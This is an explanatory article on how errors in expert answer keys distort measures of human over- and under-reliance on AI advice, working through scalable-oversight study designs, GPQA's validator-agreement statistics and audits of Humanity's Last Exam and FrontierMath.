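# When the expert answer key is wrong: ground truth in studies of reliance on AI

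## What is a hidden answer key, and why do these studies need one?

A hidden answer key is a set of correct answers that researchers keep from the participants in an experiment. Many studies of how people use AI depend on one. In a typical study, participants face questions they can't answer themselves, an AI system offers an answer they can't check, and each participant decides whether to accept it. The researchers then compare every answer with the key. An experiment with this design is a hidden-truth study. Medical researchers call the key a reference standard, and machine learning researchers usually call it ground truth.

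The experts who write many of these keys make mistakes and disagree with one another. This matters because the main finding in this kind of study is whether people trusted the right advice. If the AI was right and the key was wrong, the study counts a participant who sensibly followed the AI as trusting it too much.

### Advice that a person cannot check

AI systems know more than most of their users about many subjects, but they still get things wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI fact-checker and 475 crowd workers rate 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written. The AI matched the answer key on 87.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for the average worker, who would have done better by copying the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence score was lowest, the workers matched the key 71.3 percent of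 the time and the AI only 60.5 percent. So workers do best by following the AI on some sentences and not on others, and they have to work out which ones.

It is easy to judge whether AI advice is right when it comes with something a person can check. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) give the example of an AI that claims a maze has a path to the exit and highlights it, so anyone can check the claim by tracing the path. They argue that most tasks don't allow this kind of check. If an AI flags a hotel review as fake and highlights the words that influenced it most, the reader learns something about the AI but very little about whether the review is fake.

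Researchers who worry about supervising very capable AI systems want to study this predicament. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out a design for doing so, based on Ajeya Cotra's proposal from a year earlier, which she called "sandwiching". The AI's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants work with the AI but get no expert help, and they have no straightforward way to be certain that any of their decisions is right. Experts judge the participants' performance only at the end. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used the existing answer keys of two published question sets instead of experts.

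The design requires participants who don't know the answers. Bowman and colleagues had five people on each question set and dropped one from each because that person did far too well alone. On the exam questions, the dropped participant scored 84 percent, while the other four scored 57 percent.

Researchers could learn something with no key at all. They could count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they change their answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found both counts in common use, but neither count shows whether the person was right to agree or to switch. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a formal definition of reliance that makes the gap visible. Put in words, with the bar standing for "given that", it is

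reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ human's answer)

This formula doesn't include whether the AI's advice was correct. To judge whether a person relied on the AI too much, and not just whether they relied on it, researchers have to know which advice was wrong. In a hidden-truth study, they get that from the answer key.

### One trial, from question to score

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) show the steps clearly in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI, an OpenAI chat model, was usually but not always right.

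A participant with no legal training might start by answering A to the contract law question, before using the AI, and giving that answer a probability of 55 percent. She then chats with the model, whose answer is B. She asks for its reasons, perhaps tries to catch it in a contradiction, and finally gives B a probability of 80 percent. Recchia and colleagues count an answer as hers if she gives it more than half the probability, so her final answer is B. They then check the key. If the keyed answer is B, she was right to switch, and if it is A, the AI misled her.

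Across all participants, 55 percent of first answers and 71 percent of final answers matched the key. The AI alone scored 75 percent because the team chose each person's four questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three. People improved their scores with the AI's help and would have improved them slightly more by copying its answers. The average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53 to 81 percent. Of these figures, a study without a key could have measured only the last two.

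The scoring also needs a record of the advice, which is harder to get when the advice is a conversation. Recchia and colleagues recorded the advice as the answer the model gave when they asked it directly, before the experiment. They later read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although that earlier answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had backed the correct answer during the chat, so those participants seemed to have resisted bad advice when they had taken good advice.

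Most of the field uses this two-step design. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered once alone and again after the advice, and in 20 the participants were novices. Some experiments then tell participants the correct answer, a step that hidden-truth studies leave out. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, did this after each of 30 problems to see trust rise and fall with experience.

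### The four outcomes

In each trial, the participant either follows or rejects the advice, and the advice either matches the key or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Advice matches the key | Advice differs from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Participant follows the advice | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Participant rejects the advice | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

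Over-reliance commonly means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same definition of over-reliance and adds that it is harder to detect where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Both terms depend on whether the advice is actually right, but in practice researchers can only check whether it matches the answer key.

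Every label in the table depends on the key. If the keyed answer to a two-option question changes, each trial on that question moves to the other column, even though nobody did anything differently. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that this happened to real decisions when researchers relabelled a few X-rays.

Researchers differ over which trials to count. If a participant's first answer already agrees with the AI, her final answer reveals little about the AI's influence, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that reliance cannot be inferred from such a trial. Srinivasan and Thomason likewise look only at trials where the first answer and the advice differ. Their two rates are

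over-reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first answer, AI's answer ≠ keyed answer)

under-reliance = Pr(final answer ≠ AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first answer, AI's answer = keyed answer)

By this measure, doctors in the study accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8 percent when it was lower.

An older rule, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 experiments, ignores the participant's first answer. Suppose a participant first chooses the same wrong option as the AI and then keeps it. The older rule counts that as over-reliance, and the newer one leaves it out. Jain and colleagues instead compared groups, and counted it as over-reliance when people with the AI's help did worse than people without it on the items the AI got wrong. These choices can change the numbers considerably. All of these methods need the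 key, because each begins by separating the trials where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

A person can be labelled "over-reliant" even when following the AI was sensible. Someone who knows nothing about contract law, and knows that the AI is usually right, has good reason to follow it every time. If the AI is right on three questions in four, she will still follow wrong advice on one question in four. Fok and Weld call this scoring outcome-graded, and distinguish it from grading the strategy a person used. Most reliance scores are outcome-graded, which is why errors in the answer key distort them so much.

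### Where keys come from

An answer key is a kind of ground truth, and Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth through a series of choices, many of which nobody records. One of their examples is a well-known data set that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, based on a field guide. When a mushroom's edibility was unknown, the compiler cautiously labelled it poisonous. Later users have treated the labels as fact, and nobody can now tell from the data which mushrooms were the unknown ones.

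The keys in reliance studies come from four main sources. Often a person with relevant knowledge writes both the question and the answer, or several trained people label existing material and the majority label becomes the key. Jain and colleagues used the second method, with three raters for each sentence. The writer of a key may be mistaken, and the participants are in no position to notice. Some teams have no expert at all. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies, had AI systems argue over them, and found that human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. They acknowledge that no domain expert verified the statements. The statements may still be correctly marked as true or false, but any errors would make the reported improvement less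 reliable.

Researchers can also take the answer from a passage that participants are not allowed to see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions about science fiction stories. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge helps very little, and the judges had to rely on what the debaters told them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection and kept only questions where every reader with unlimited time had chosen the keyed answer and rated it unambiguous. The risk with such a key is that the passage supports a second reading that the question writer did not think of.

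For predictions, a later event can settle the answer. Fok and Weld list earlier experiments, including some on predicting stock prices and whether a defendant will commit another crime. But the record may miss the event. For example, if the police never discover a crime, it is recorded in the data as no crime.

Finally, a machine can check answers, for instance by running code to see whether it works. Such checks can pass wrong answers. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that 31 percent of one company's kernels (small, speed-critical programs) that an automatic test had graded correct were wrong.

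These sources differ most in how someone who doubts an answer can check it. She can read the hidden passage, write a better test for the code, or check a forecast against the records. To check an expert's answer, she needs another expert, who may also be wrong. An expert's judgment is often the only answer key available in law, medicine and advanced science, where people most need help from an AI that knows more than they do.

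### Three faults in one question

A key can fail in different ways, and the differences matter because the repairs differ. Take an invented question with four options:

*Which is the longest river in the world? (A) Amazon (B) Nile (C) Yangtze (D) Mississippi*

Suppose the keyed answer is C, the Yangtze. The Nile and the Amazon are both longer, so geographers can agree that C is wrong, whatever else they dispute. A keyed answer that is false is called a key error.

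Now suppose the writer had asked for the "biggest" river and marked A, the Amazon, as correct. The Amazon carries far more water than any other river, so A is a good answer to one reading of the question. But a participant who takes "biggest" to mean longest has good reason to choose the Nile. The fault here is the question's ambiguous wording. Other badly posed questions, such as those that leave out a fact the reader needs or offer no correct option, belong in the same category, and the remedy in each case is to rewrite the question.

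If the question returns to its original wording, "longest", and A remains the keyed answer, the item is contested. Competent experts understand the question in the same way but disagree about the answer, and have not established a single one. Most reference books give the Nile, but some surveys have put the Amazon ahead, and the result depends on which headstream counts as the Amazon's source and which channel as its mouth. The distinction between contested and ambiguous items is not perfectly sharp, since "length" could itself be called vague. But replacing "biggest" with "longest" removes the ambiguity without settling the dispute over the Amazon's source.

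Lists of benchmark faults do not always make these distinctions. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* separates ambiguous questions from incorrect keys and adds grading faults, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4", but it has no separate category for contested items. A member of the team behind GPQA, a set of very hard science questions written by experts, acknowledges in a post for NYU that some of its questions contain mistakes, have ambiguous wording or seem to lack a correct answer. Some keys also have no value for disputed claims. Jain and colleagues let people rate a sentence as "Disputed", but their key had only two values, so they counted that rating as "Inaccurate". A person who rightly saw that good sources conflict could lose the point.

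None of this is visible on the score sheet. Suppose the AI recommends the Nile in all three versions of the river question, and a participant who first picked the Mississippi switches to the Nile each time. The keyed answer is the Yangtze in one version and the Amazon in the other two, so she is scored as over-reliant all three times.

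## What does it show when a second expert disagrees with the key?

If a question has one right answer and two experts answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which. An expert who rejects the keyed answer may have found an error in the key or may have made a mistake, and a count of disagreements doesn't separate the two.

GPQA, the set of graduate science questions from the last section, is a good case to study because its team recorded how often its experts disagreed and then read their comments. The team built it for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In his slides for *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), Sam Bowman of NYU anticipated demonstrations in which AI debaters would help people answer GPQA questions once language models had improved.

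*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got only 34 percent right (guessing would give 25 percent), even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on each question.

### How GPQA's experts checked one another

David Rein, GPQA's lead author, says in his NYU post that a specialist wrote each question and its answer, and two other experts in the same field, the validators, then tried to answer it. The validators gave the writer's answer 65 percent of the time across all the questions the team collected, before any filtering. Rein concludes that up to 35 percent of the questions could contain mistakes.

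Rein doesn't think every disagreement means the key is wrong. The questions are very hard, and two people in the same subfield can know different things, so some validators will have got good questions wrong. The team read all the validators' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had admitted or described their own mistake. A quarter of the 35 percent that disagreed is just under 9 percentage points, and adding that to the 65 percent that agreed gives the 74 percent agreement that Rein uses from then on.

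This adjustment depends on validators noticing their own mistakes. Some will have missed theirs, which would put the share of sound questions above 74 percent. But a validator who admits a mistake has evidently seen the writer's answer, and might defer to a writer who is wrong.

Most people who quote a GPQA score mean GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both validators gave the keyed answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. Taken at face value, the rule for validators would make every Diamond question sound, since it leaves no disagreement unexplained.

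Rein puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74 and 100 percent, because a faulty question can get through when a validator picks the keyed answer for a bad reason. At 74 percent, the validators' agreement has filtered out nothing and Diamond is no better than the full set. The share reaches 100 percent only if no validator ever agreed by mistake. Rein guesses that such mistakes are rare, but he calls this an intuition and hasn't measured it. The only test he can think of is to have the writer and the validators talk through every question to see whether they understood it in the same way.

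Recent AI scores suggest that wrong keys are fairly rare in Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45 percent, or 189 of the 198 questions. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, a model with that score must have given the writer's wrong answer about 40 times. That seems unlikely unless the model had seen the key in training or the writers' mistakes were easy to predict. The score is much weaker evidence about questions with faulty wording but a usable key.

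### A faulty question that experts could still answer

One physics question in GPQA drew public criticism for this kind of fault. It concerned a depolarizing channel, a process that adds noise to a quantum state. Physicists describe the channel with a set of matrices called Kraus operators. The question referred to the Kraus operators "of the given state", which makes no sense because only channels have Kraus operators. According to Rein, one of the coefficients in the question was also wrong.

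Experts could find the keyed answer anyway. The first validator wrote "I made a careless mistake, indeed" and sided with the writer. This validator said a solver could have skipped the calculation and ruled out the wrong options by checking them against certain general conditions. The second validator pointed out the faulty wording and supplied a correct version, but the team revised questions only once, after the first validation, so the fault stayed in. A physicist who contacted Rein after the release could also tell that the keyed answer was right despite the wrong coefficient. He relied on the general requirements that the output depend linearly on the input state and that the operators satisfy a completeness condition, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

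A validator who agrees with the key has worked out which option the question writer wanted, usually because that option is right. But an expert can also reach it by elimination, by seeing past a typo, or by sharing the writer's misconception. This makes agreement a poor check on wording. An expert may silently correct a badly written question, while a participant in a hidden-truth study, who lacks her training, has to answer it as written.

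### Why the agreement rate doesn't show who was wrong

A little arithmetic shows how far the agreement rate falls short of an error rate. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong keyed answer and *v* the probability that a validator gives the right answer. For now, assume that *v* is the same whether the key is right or wrong. The validator and the key can then agree in two ways. Both can be right, which happens on a share (1 − e)v of the questions. Or both can be wrong and happen to choose the same wrong answer. Let *q*, the matching chance, be the probability that a wrong answer coincides with a wrong keyed answer. Then

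agreement = (1 − e)v + e(1 − v)q

A question with four options has three wrong ones, so if they are all equally tempting, q is 1/3.

Suppose that 10 percent of the keyed answers are wrong and validators are right 82 percent of the time. The key and the validator are both right on 0.90 × 0.82 = 73.8 percent of the questions, and both make the same mistake on 0.10 × 0.18 × 1/3 = 0.6 percent, so they agree on about 74 percent, as in GPQA. If instead 20 percent of the keyed answers are wrong and validators are right 92 percent of the time, these figures become 73.6 and 0.5 percent, and the agreement rate is still about 74 percent even though the key has twice as many errors.

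| Wrong keys (e) | Validator accuracy (v) | Agreement | Chance that the key is wrong if one validator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| 20% | 92% | 74% | 75% |
| 26% | 100% | 74% | 100% |

Someone judging a single disputed question needs the last column. If 10 percent of the key is wrong, the writer is more likely to be right, but at 20 percent the validator is. She can't work out which error rate applies from the agreement rate alone, because the formula still has two unknowns after she chooses a value for q. She could solve for e if she knew how accurate the validators were, but to measure their accuracy she would need a key she already trusted.

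The validators' admissions of error show that they caused at least some of the original disagreements, so the writers were not to blame for the whole 35 percent. The admissions don't show who was wrong in the other 26 percent.

More than 26 percent of the keys could be wrong. The table assumes that validators rarely repeat a writer's mistake, which may be false for questions that exploit a common misconception. Suppose that 30 percent of the keys are wrong, and that validators get 92 percent of the correctly keyed questions right and repeat the writer's wrong answer on a third of the wrongly keyed ones. Agreement would again be about 74 percent (64.4 + 10).

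### What two agreeing validators prove

Agreement from two validators is much stronger evidence than agreement from one, but only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose 20 percent of the keys are wrong, validators are right 92 percent of the time, and both validators chose the keyed answer to a question.

If all errors are independent, the probability that the key is right and both validators agree with it is 0.80 × 0.92², or 0.677. For the key to be wrong, both validators must have erred and both must have landed on the writer's wrong option. The probability of that is 0.20 × (0.08 × 1/3)², or about 0.00014. So

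Pr(key right | both agree) = 0.677 / (0.677 + 0.00014) ≈ 99.98%

On these assumptions, validation would turn a full set with a fifth of its keys wrong into a subset with practically none.

But experts in a field often learn from the same textbooks, and some of what they learn is wrong. Suppose that when a writer is wrong because of a misconception, each validator shares it half the time. The probability that the key is wrong and both validators still agree rises from 0.00014 to 0.20 × 0.5², or 0.05. Confidence in the key falls to 0.677/0.727, about 93 percent. In a set of 198 questions that passed this way, about 14 would have a wrong key, and their validation records would look the same as those of the other questions.

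The fall is slightly larger if the assumptions are adjusted to fit GPQA. With that much sharing, the validators would agree with the key 84 percent of the time, but Rein reports 74 percent. To lower agreement to 74 percent, their accuracy on correctly keyed questions has to drop to 80 percent, and confidence in a key that both endorse is then about 91 percent.

It also matters whether the validators came to the misconception independently. If there is a 50 percent chance that the whole field was taught the same mistake, either both validators will repeat it or neither will. Confidence then falls to about 87 percent, roughly what one validator's agreement would have given. A third or fourth validator from the same background would add very little.

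AI systems can share errors in the same way. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared seven models' answers with GPQA Diamond's key. It treats unanimous agreement on a different option as a reason to review the question, not as proof that the key is wrong, because the models may all lack the same knowledge or misread the question in the same way. A manual check of three Diamond questions found independent evidence that the key was wrong on one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third repeated one of its wrong options. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) counted the key as correct on all six Diamond questions that its method flagged, because non-experts couldn't reliably settle them.

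### What the pattern of three answers adds

The two explanations in the table give the same agreement rate, but GPQA's records can help separate them because each question has answers from its writer and two validators. A researcher can count how often both validators chose the same option and the writer chose a different one. If 10 percent of the keys are wrong and validators are 82 percent accurate, this should happen on about 8 percent of the questions. If 20 percent are wrong and validators are 92 percent accurate, it should happen on about 17 percent.

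This is an instance of a general result in statistics. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) studies yes-or-no labels from people who make mistakes. The labels of one person, or of two people with no further information, generally don't determine how often each person errs. With two people there are five unknowns: each person's rate of wrongly saying yes, each person's rate of wrongly saying no, and the share of items that are truly yes. Their joint answers supply only three independent frequencies. With three people, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

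*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) likewise finds that three people are enough under mild conditions, if they have labelled enough of the same items. Hanada and Futami need only two people if the items can also be sorted into two groups with different shares of true yes answers. These results all assume that people's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

GPQA doesn't quite fit these conditions. Writers revised their questions after the first validation, so the two validators didn't always answer the same text. A more serious problem is that the validators' errors may not be independent, for the reasons just given, and shared errors are hard to test for from the answers alone.

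Medical statisticians often face this problem when they judge several tests for a disease without a perfect test to compare them with. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same sick patients. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of settings, then analyzed the data as if all the tests' errors were independent.

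The analysis typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two linked tests (the share of sick patients they detect) by about 9 percentage points. It also tended to underestimate how well the other two tests cleared healthy patients. The usual diagnostic checks identified the linked pair in only 10 to 12 percent of the data sets, but pointed to the two unlinked tests in 50 to 65 percent.

If the writer and validator of an answer key share a misconception, their agreement can make both look reliable and make a third expert who has the right answer look careless. Statisticians can add a term for shared errors, but this creates more unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that with such a term their data no longer contained enough information for a unique solution.

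### What follows from disagreement alone

Some conclusions need no assumption about independence. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) examines which sets of grades are logically possible given only people's answers. Two experts who disagree anywhere on a test can't both have a perfect score, but complete agreement doesn't show whether they are right, since both could have every answer right or every answer wrong.

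The same reasoning applies to a suspect key, which is just one more person's set of answers. In GPQA, the writers and validators still disagree on 26 percent of the answers after the team's adjustment. At least one side is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 26 percent. Both sides could be right 87 percent of the time, but they couldn't both do better than that.

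Corrada-Emmanuel wants researchers who build a key from disagreeing experts to report a figure of this kind. It is more informative than an agreement rate alone because it shows how accurate the experts could be at best, though it doesn't estimate how accurate they are. The writers could be right every time and the validators could have made all the errors, or both could be wrong on some questions where they agree.

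Corrada-Emmanuel's own example uses the accuracy on each type of answer separately. Human graders and GPT-4 judged 25 pairs of chatbot responses, saying whether the first was better, the second was better or the two tied. The human graders gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and GPT-4 gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. If the true key had eight ties, GPT-4 could have been right on at most three of them, because it called only three ties. The method repeats this check for all 351 ways a key could divide 25 pairs among the three verdicts, to find a level of accuracy that the human graders and GPT-4 can't both have reached on every verdict, whatever the key is.

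He puts that level at anything above 46 percent, but his counts allow a higher one. If the key had 6, 15 and 4 of the three verdicts, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of each. Above two thirds, no possible key works. The method is sound, but the corrected figure makes the alarm less sensitive than he reports.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, recommend this sort of check when a key exists but somebody suspects it is wrong. They acknowledge its main weakness, which is that it can't detect anything if everyone makes the same mistakes. They also show that, on a test with two possible answers, two complete sets of grades remain possible even if errors are assumed to be independent. In the simplest case, one expert is either right or wrong on every question. Checking one answer would then settle all the grades,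 but somebody has to know the correct answer to that question.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) makes the general point that, without a key, logic can show that a set of grades is consistent but not that they are true. It can't even show that a question has a right answer. A researcher can use disagreement between experts to choose which questions to recheck. To find out who was wrong, she has to establish the answer another way, such as through a fresh derivation or a source that neither expert used. Auditors have now done this for several well-known tests.

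## How many expert answers fail when a test is audited, and why?

Auditors have rechecked two well-known expert tests thoroughly enough to show how often the answers in their keys fail. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects, released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Both tests are meant to measure AI systems, but researchers who need questions that their participants can't answer sometimes take both the questions and the answer key from a published test, as Bowman and colleagues did.

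Auditors have found faults in anywhere from 5% to nearly half of a test, depending on when they checked it and what they counted as a fault.

### Chemistry and biology in HLE

FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature, found some of HLE's chemistry and biology answers puzzling and asked experts in both fields to investigate. In July 2025 it reported that 29 percent of the text-only questions in these subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, then released a smaller set of vetted questions. The 95 percent confidence interval is 3.7 points either way, which allows for chance but not for mistakes by the checkers.

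HLE's organisers responded with their own check. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the keyed answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. They estimate the rate for all the exam's public questions at 15.4 percent. When they recounted the reviews of the same biology, chemistry and health sample under a looser rule, which flagged a question if even one expert dissented, the figure rose from 18 to 25 percent. They consider this rule close to the one FutureHouse used.

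The counting rule therefore accounts for about 7 of the 11 points between the two headline figures. The other 4 points are little evidence of a disagreement, since 25 percent is just outside FutureHouse's interval and the two groups checked different selections of questions.

A rule about how many reviewers must object can matter this much because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that two experts review each question, that 17.8 percent of the keyed answers are wrong, and that both experts always notice these but each also objects by mistake to 4.5 percent of the sound answers. Then 18 percent of the questions will draw objections from both experts, and 25 percent from at least one. The lower figure is much closer to the true error rate here because two experts rarely make the same false objection.

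But the same two figures could also come from reviewers who miss errors. Suppose that 25.7 percent of the keyed answers are wrong, and that each expert notices 84 percent of these errors and never objects to a sound answer. Both experts will again object to 18 percent of the answers, and at least one will object to 25 percent. In this case the higher figure is closer to the truth, because requiring two objections excludes the errors that only one expert caught. The choice between 18 and 25 percent depends on whether the reviewers more often objected to sound answers or missed wrong ones.

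Phan and colleagues defend their figure as normal for tests at this level, and point out that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. This is reasonable as a point about medicine, but it is a weaker defence of an exam whose reviewers were told to accept only questions with "an objectively correct, univocal answer". If competent doctors disagree about a question, it shouldn't have a single keyed answer, even if nobody can show that the answer is false.

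### Checking the whole exam

A team from the Chinese company Alibaba later checked all 2,500 questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided each item into the question, the final answer and the rationale (the writer's explanation of how to reach the answer). Outside specialists judged each part. The team also had several AI models attempt the questions eight times each, to see whether they could reproduce the keyed answers. The team's own experts then passed an item only if they had positive reasons to think that both its question and its answer were sound.

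668 items passed unchanged. Where a fault looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, AI models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised items. They labelled the remaining 689 uncertain.

These numbers don't show that 73 percent of HLE is wrong, because the auditors couldn't settle the uncertain items. Some needed a specialist or an authoritative source that the team didn't have, and on others the experts still disagreed. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought it could check the result. In engineering and the humanities, its reviewers marked around three quarters of the rationales as uncertain and almost none as false.

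Some revised items had correct answers and only a faulty rationale, which does not affect scoring. Among the 1,832 items that failed the initial check, most of the questions were well posed and about half of the answers were fully valid, but bad rationales outnumbered good ones. For the mathematics items in this group, the reviewers accepted more than 92 percent of the questions and 59.6 percent of the answers, but rejected 65.9 percent of the rationales. They judged 36.8 percent of the answers to be wrong.

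When the fault was in the answer, the answer was usually false (about 70 percent of cases in chemistry and 97 percent in biology and medicine). The rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Faults in the questions were more varied. In computer science, 95 percent of them were notation or terminology errors that obscured the meaning, which an editor could fix without knowing the answer.

AI models' scores can be used to estimate how many items had a fault that could affect scoring. Zhai and colleagues tested leading models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, rose about 10 points, from 33.4 to 43.3 percent. On the items whose question or answer the auditors had changed, it rose 38 points, from 14.4 to 52.5 percent. The other items stayed the same, so the whole rise should come from the changed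 ones, which must then make up about 10/38 of the test, or 26 percent. Five of the seven models in the published results also give 26 percent, and the other two give 24 and 29.

The auditors changed the question or the answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items. This is well below the 46 percent of the exam that they revised in some way, though the uncertain items may contain further errors. The result is in line with FutureHouse's. Among the biology and medicine items that failed the initial check, 38.2 percent had a wrong answer. If these subjects failed that check as often as the exam as a whole, about 28 percent of all answers in these subjects were wrong.

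The rise in scores probably makes the models look slightly more accurate than they are. Zhai and colleagues treated AI answers as evidence and let experts decide, but an item was more likely to be rechecked if every model contradicted the key. The audit was therefore more likely to miss wrong answers that the models shared with the key, and correcting those would have lowered the models' scores.

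Some of the corrections look beyond dispute. One key gave a general formula in algebraic geometry, and working out small cases showed that it was wrong. Another item described a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. Its key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, but the nerve starts from a cluster of cells in the midbrain. In a chemistry item, the question itself used incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions.

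At least one correction is open to argument. The question concerned speculative decoding, a method of speeding up a language model. A "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. To test their software, engineers can use the same model in both roles. The question asked what acceptance rate they should expect, and the keyed answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips run the two roles through different routines and get slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. The chance of accepting a piece of text *t* is

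r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

and the ratio is 1 if the two models are identical. The new answer is correct in theory, but the old one describes what an engineer may actually see on the machine. A better repair would have been to change the question so that it said which of the two it wanted.

### FrontierMath's growing error count

Mathematics should be easier to audit, since nobody has to weigh one published study against another. The estimated error rate was low for the test announced in Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024). More than 60 mathematicians helped to write the problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days, and other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared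 this to the error rate in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs.

By October 2025, Epoch AI put its original estimate of FrontierMath's error rate at 7 percent. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) says this included fatally ambiguous questions, wrong keys and faults in the programs that check submitted answers. Epoch then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10 percent as a precaution.

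In May 2026, Epoch AI announced a much larger number on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and staff believed most of the flags were valid. The total was even higher after human reviewers had finished. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent, were faulty.

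A change of definition can't explain most of the increase from 7 to 42 percent, because both figures count more than false answers. The 42 percent covers every problem that Epoch corrected or removed, and the 7 percent also included ambiguous questions and faulty checking programs. The problem set grew after the first sample, so the figures don't describe exactly the same problems. If that sample was nevertheless typical, the second reviewers caught about one fault in eight.

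The reviewers most likely missed these faults because they hadn't solved the problems from scratch. If a problem takes a specialist days, a reviewer will be tempted to read the author's solution and judge whether the method works. That should catch a wrong approach, but it can easily miss a dropped factor, an overlooked special case or a condition the author assumed but left out of the question. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical", which fits this explanation.

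Few people could have checked the problems more thoroughly. When the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers looked at some of the research-level problems, he said they were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them. Even one of the sample problems that Epoch released to the public, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, contained a formula that made no sense. Its author fixed it after a reader pointed this out.

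The format of the answers also makes small slips costly. To prevent lucky guesses, the authors chose large numbers or complicated mathematical objects as answers, so that someone who hadn't done the mathematics would have less than a 1 percent chance of being right. But a single slip in a long calculation will then usually make the keyed answer wrong. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and its author makes a mistake in 1 percent of them. The chance of at least one mistake is

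1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

A careful author could therefore get about 39 percent of such problems wrong before any review. The number of steps is invented, but the calculation shows that even careful, qualified authors could have an error rate like FrontierMath's.

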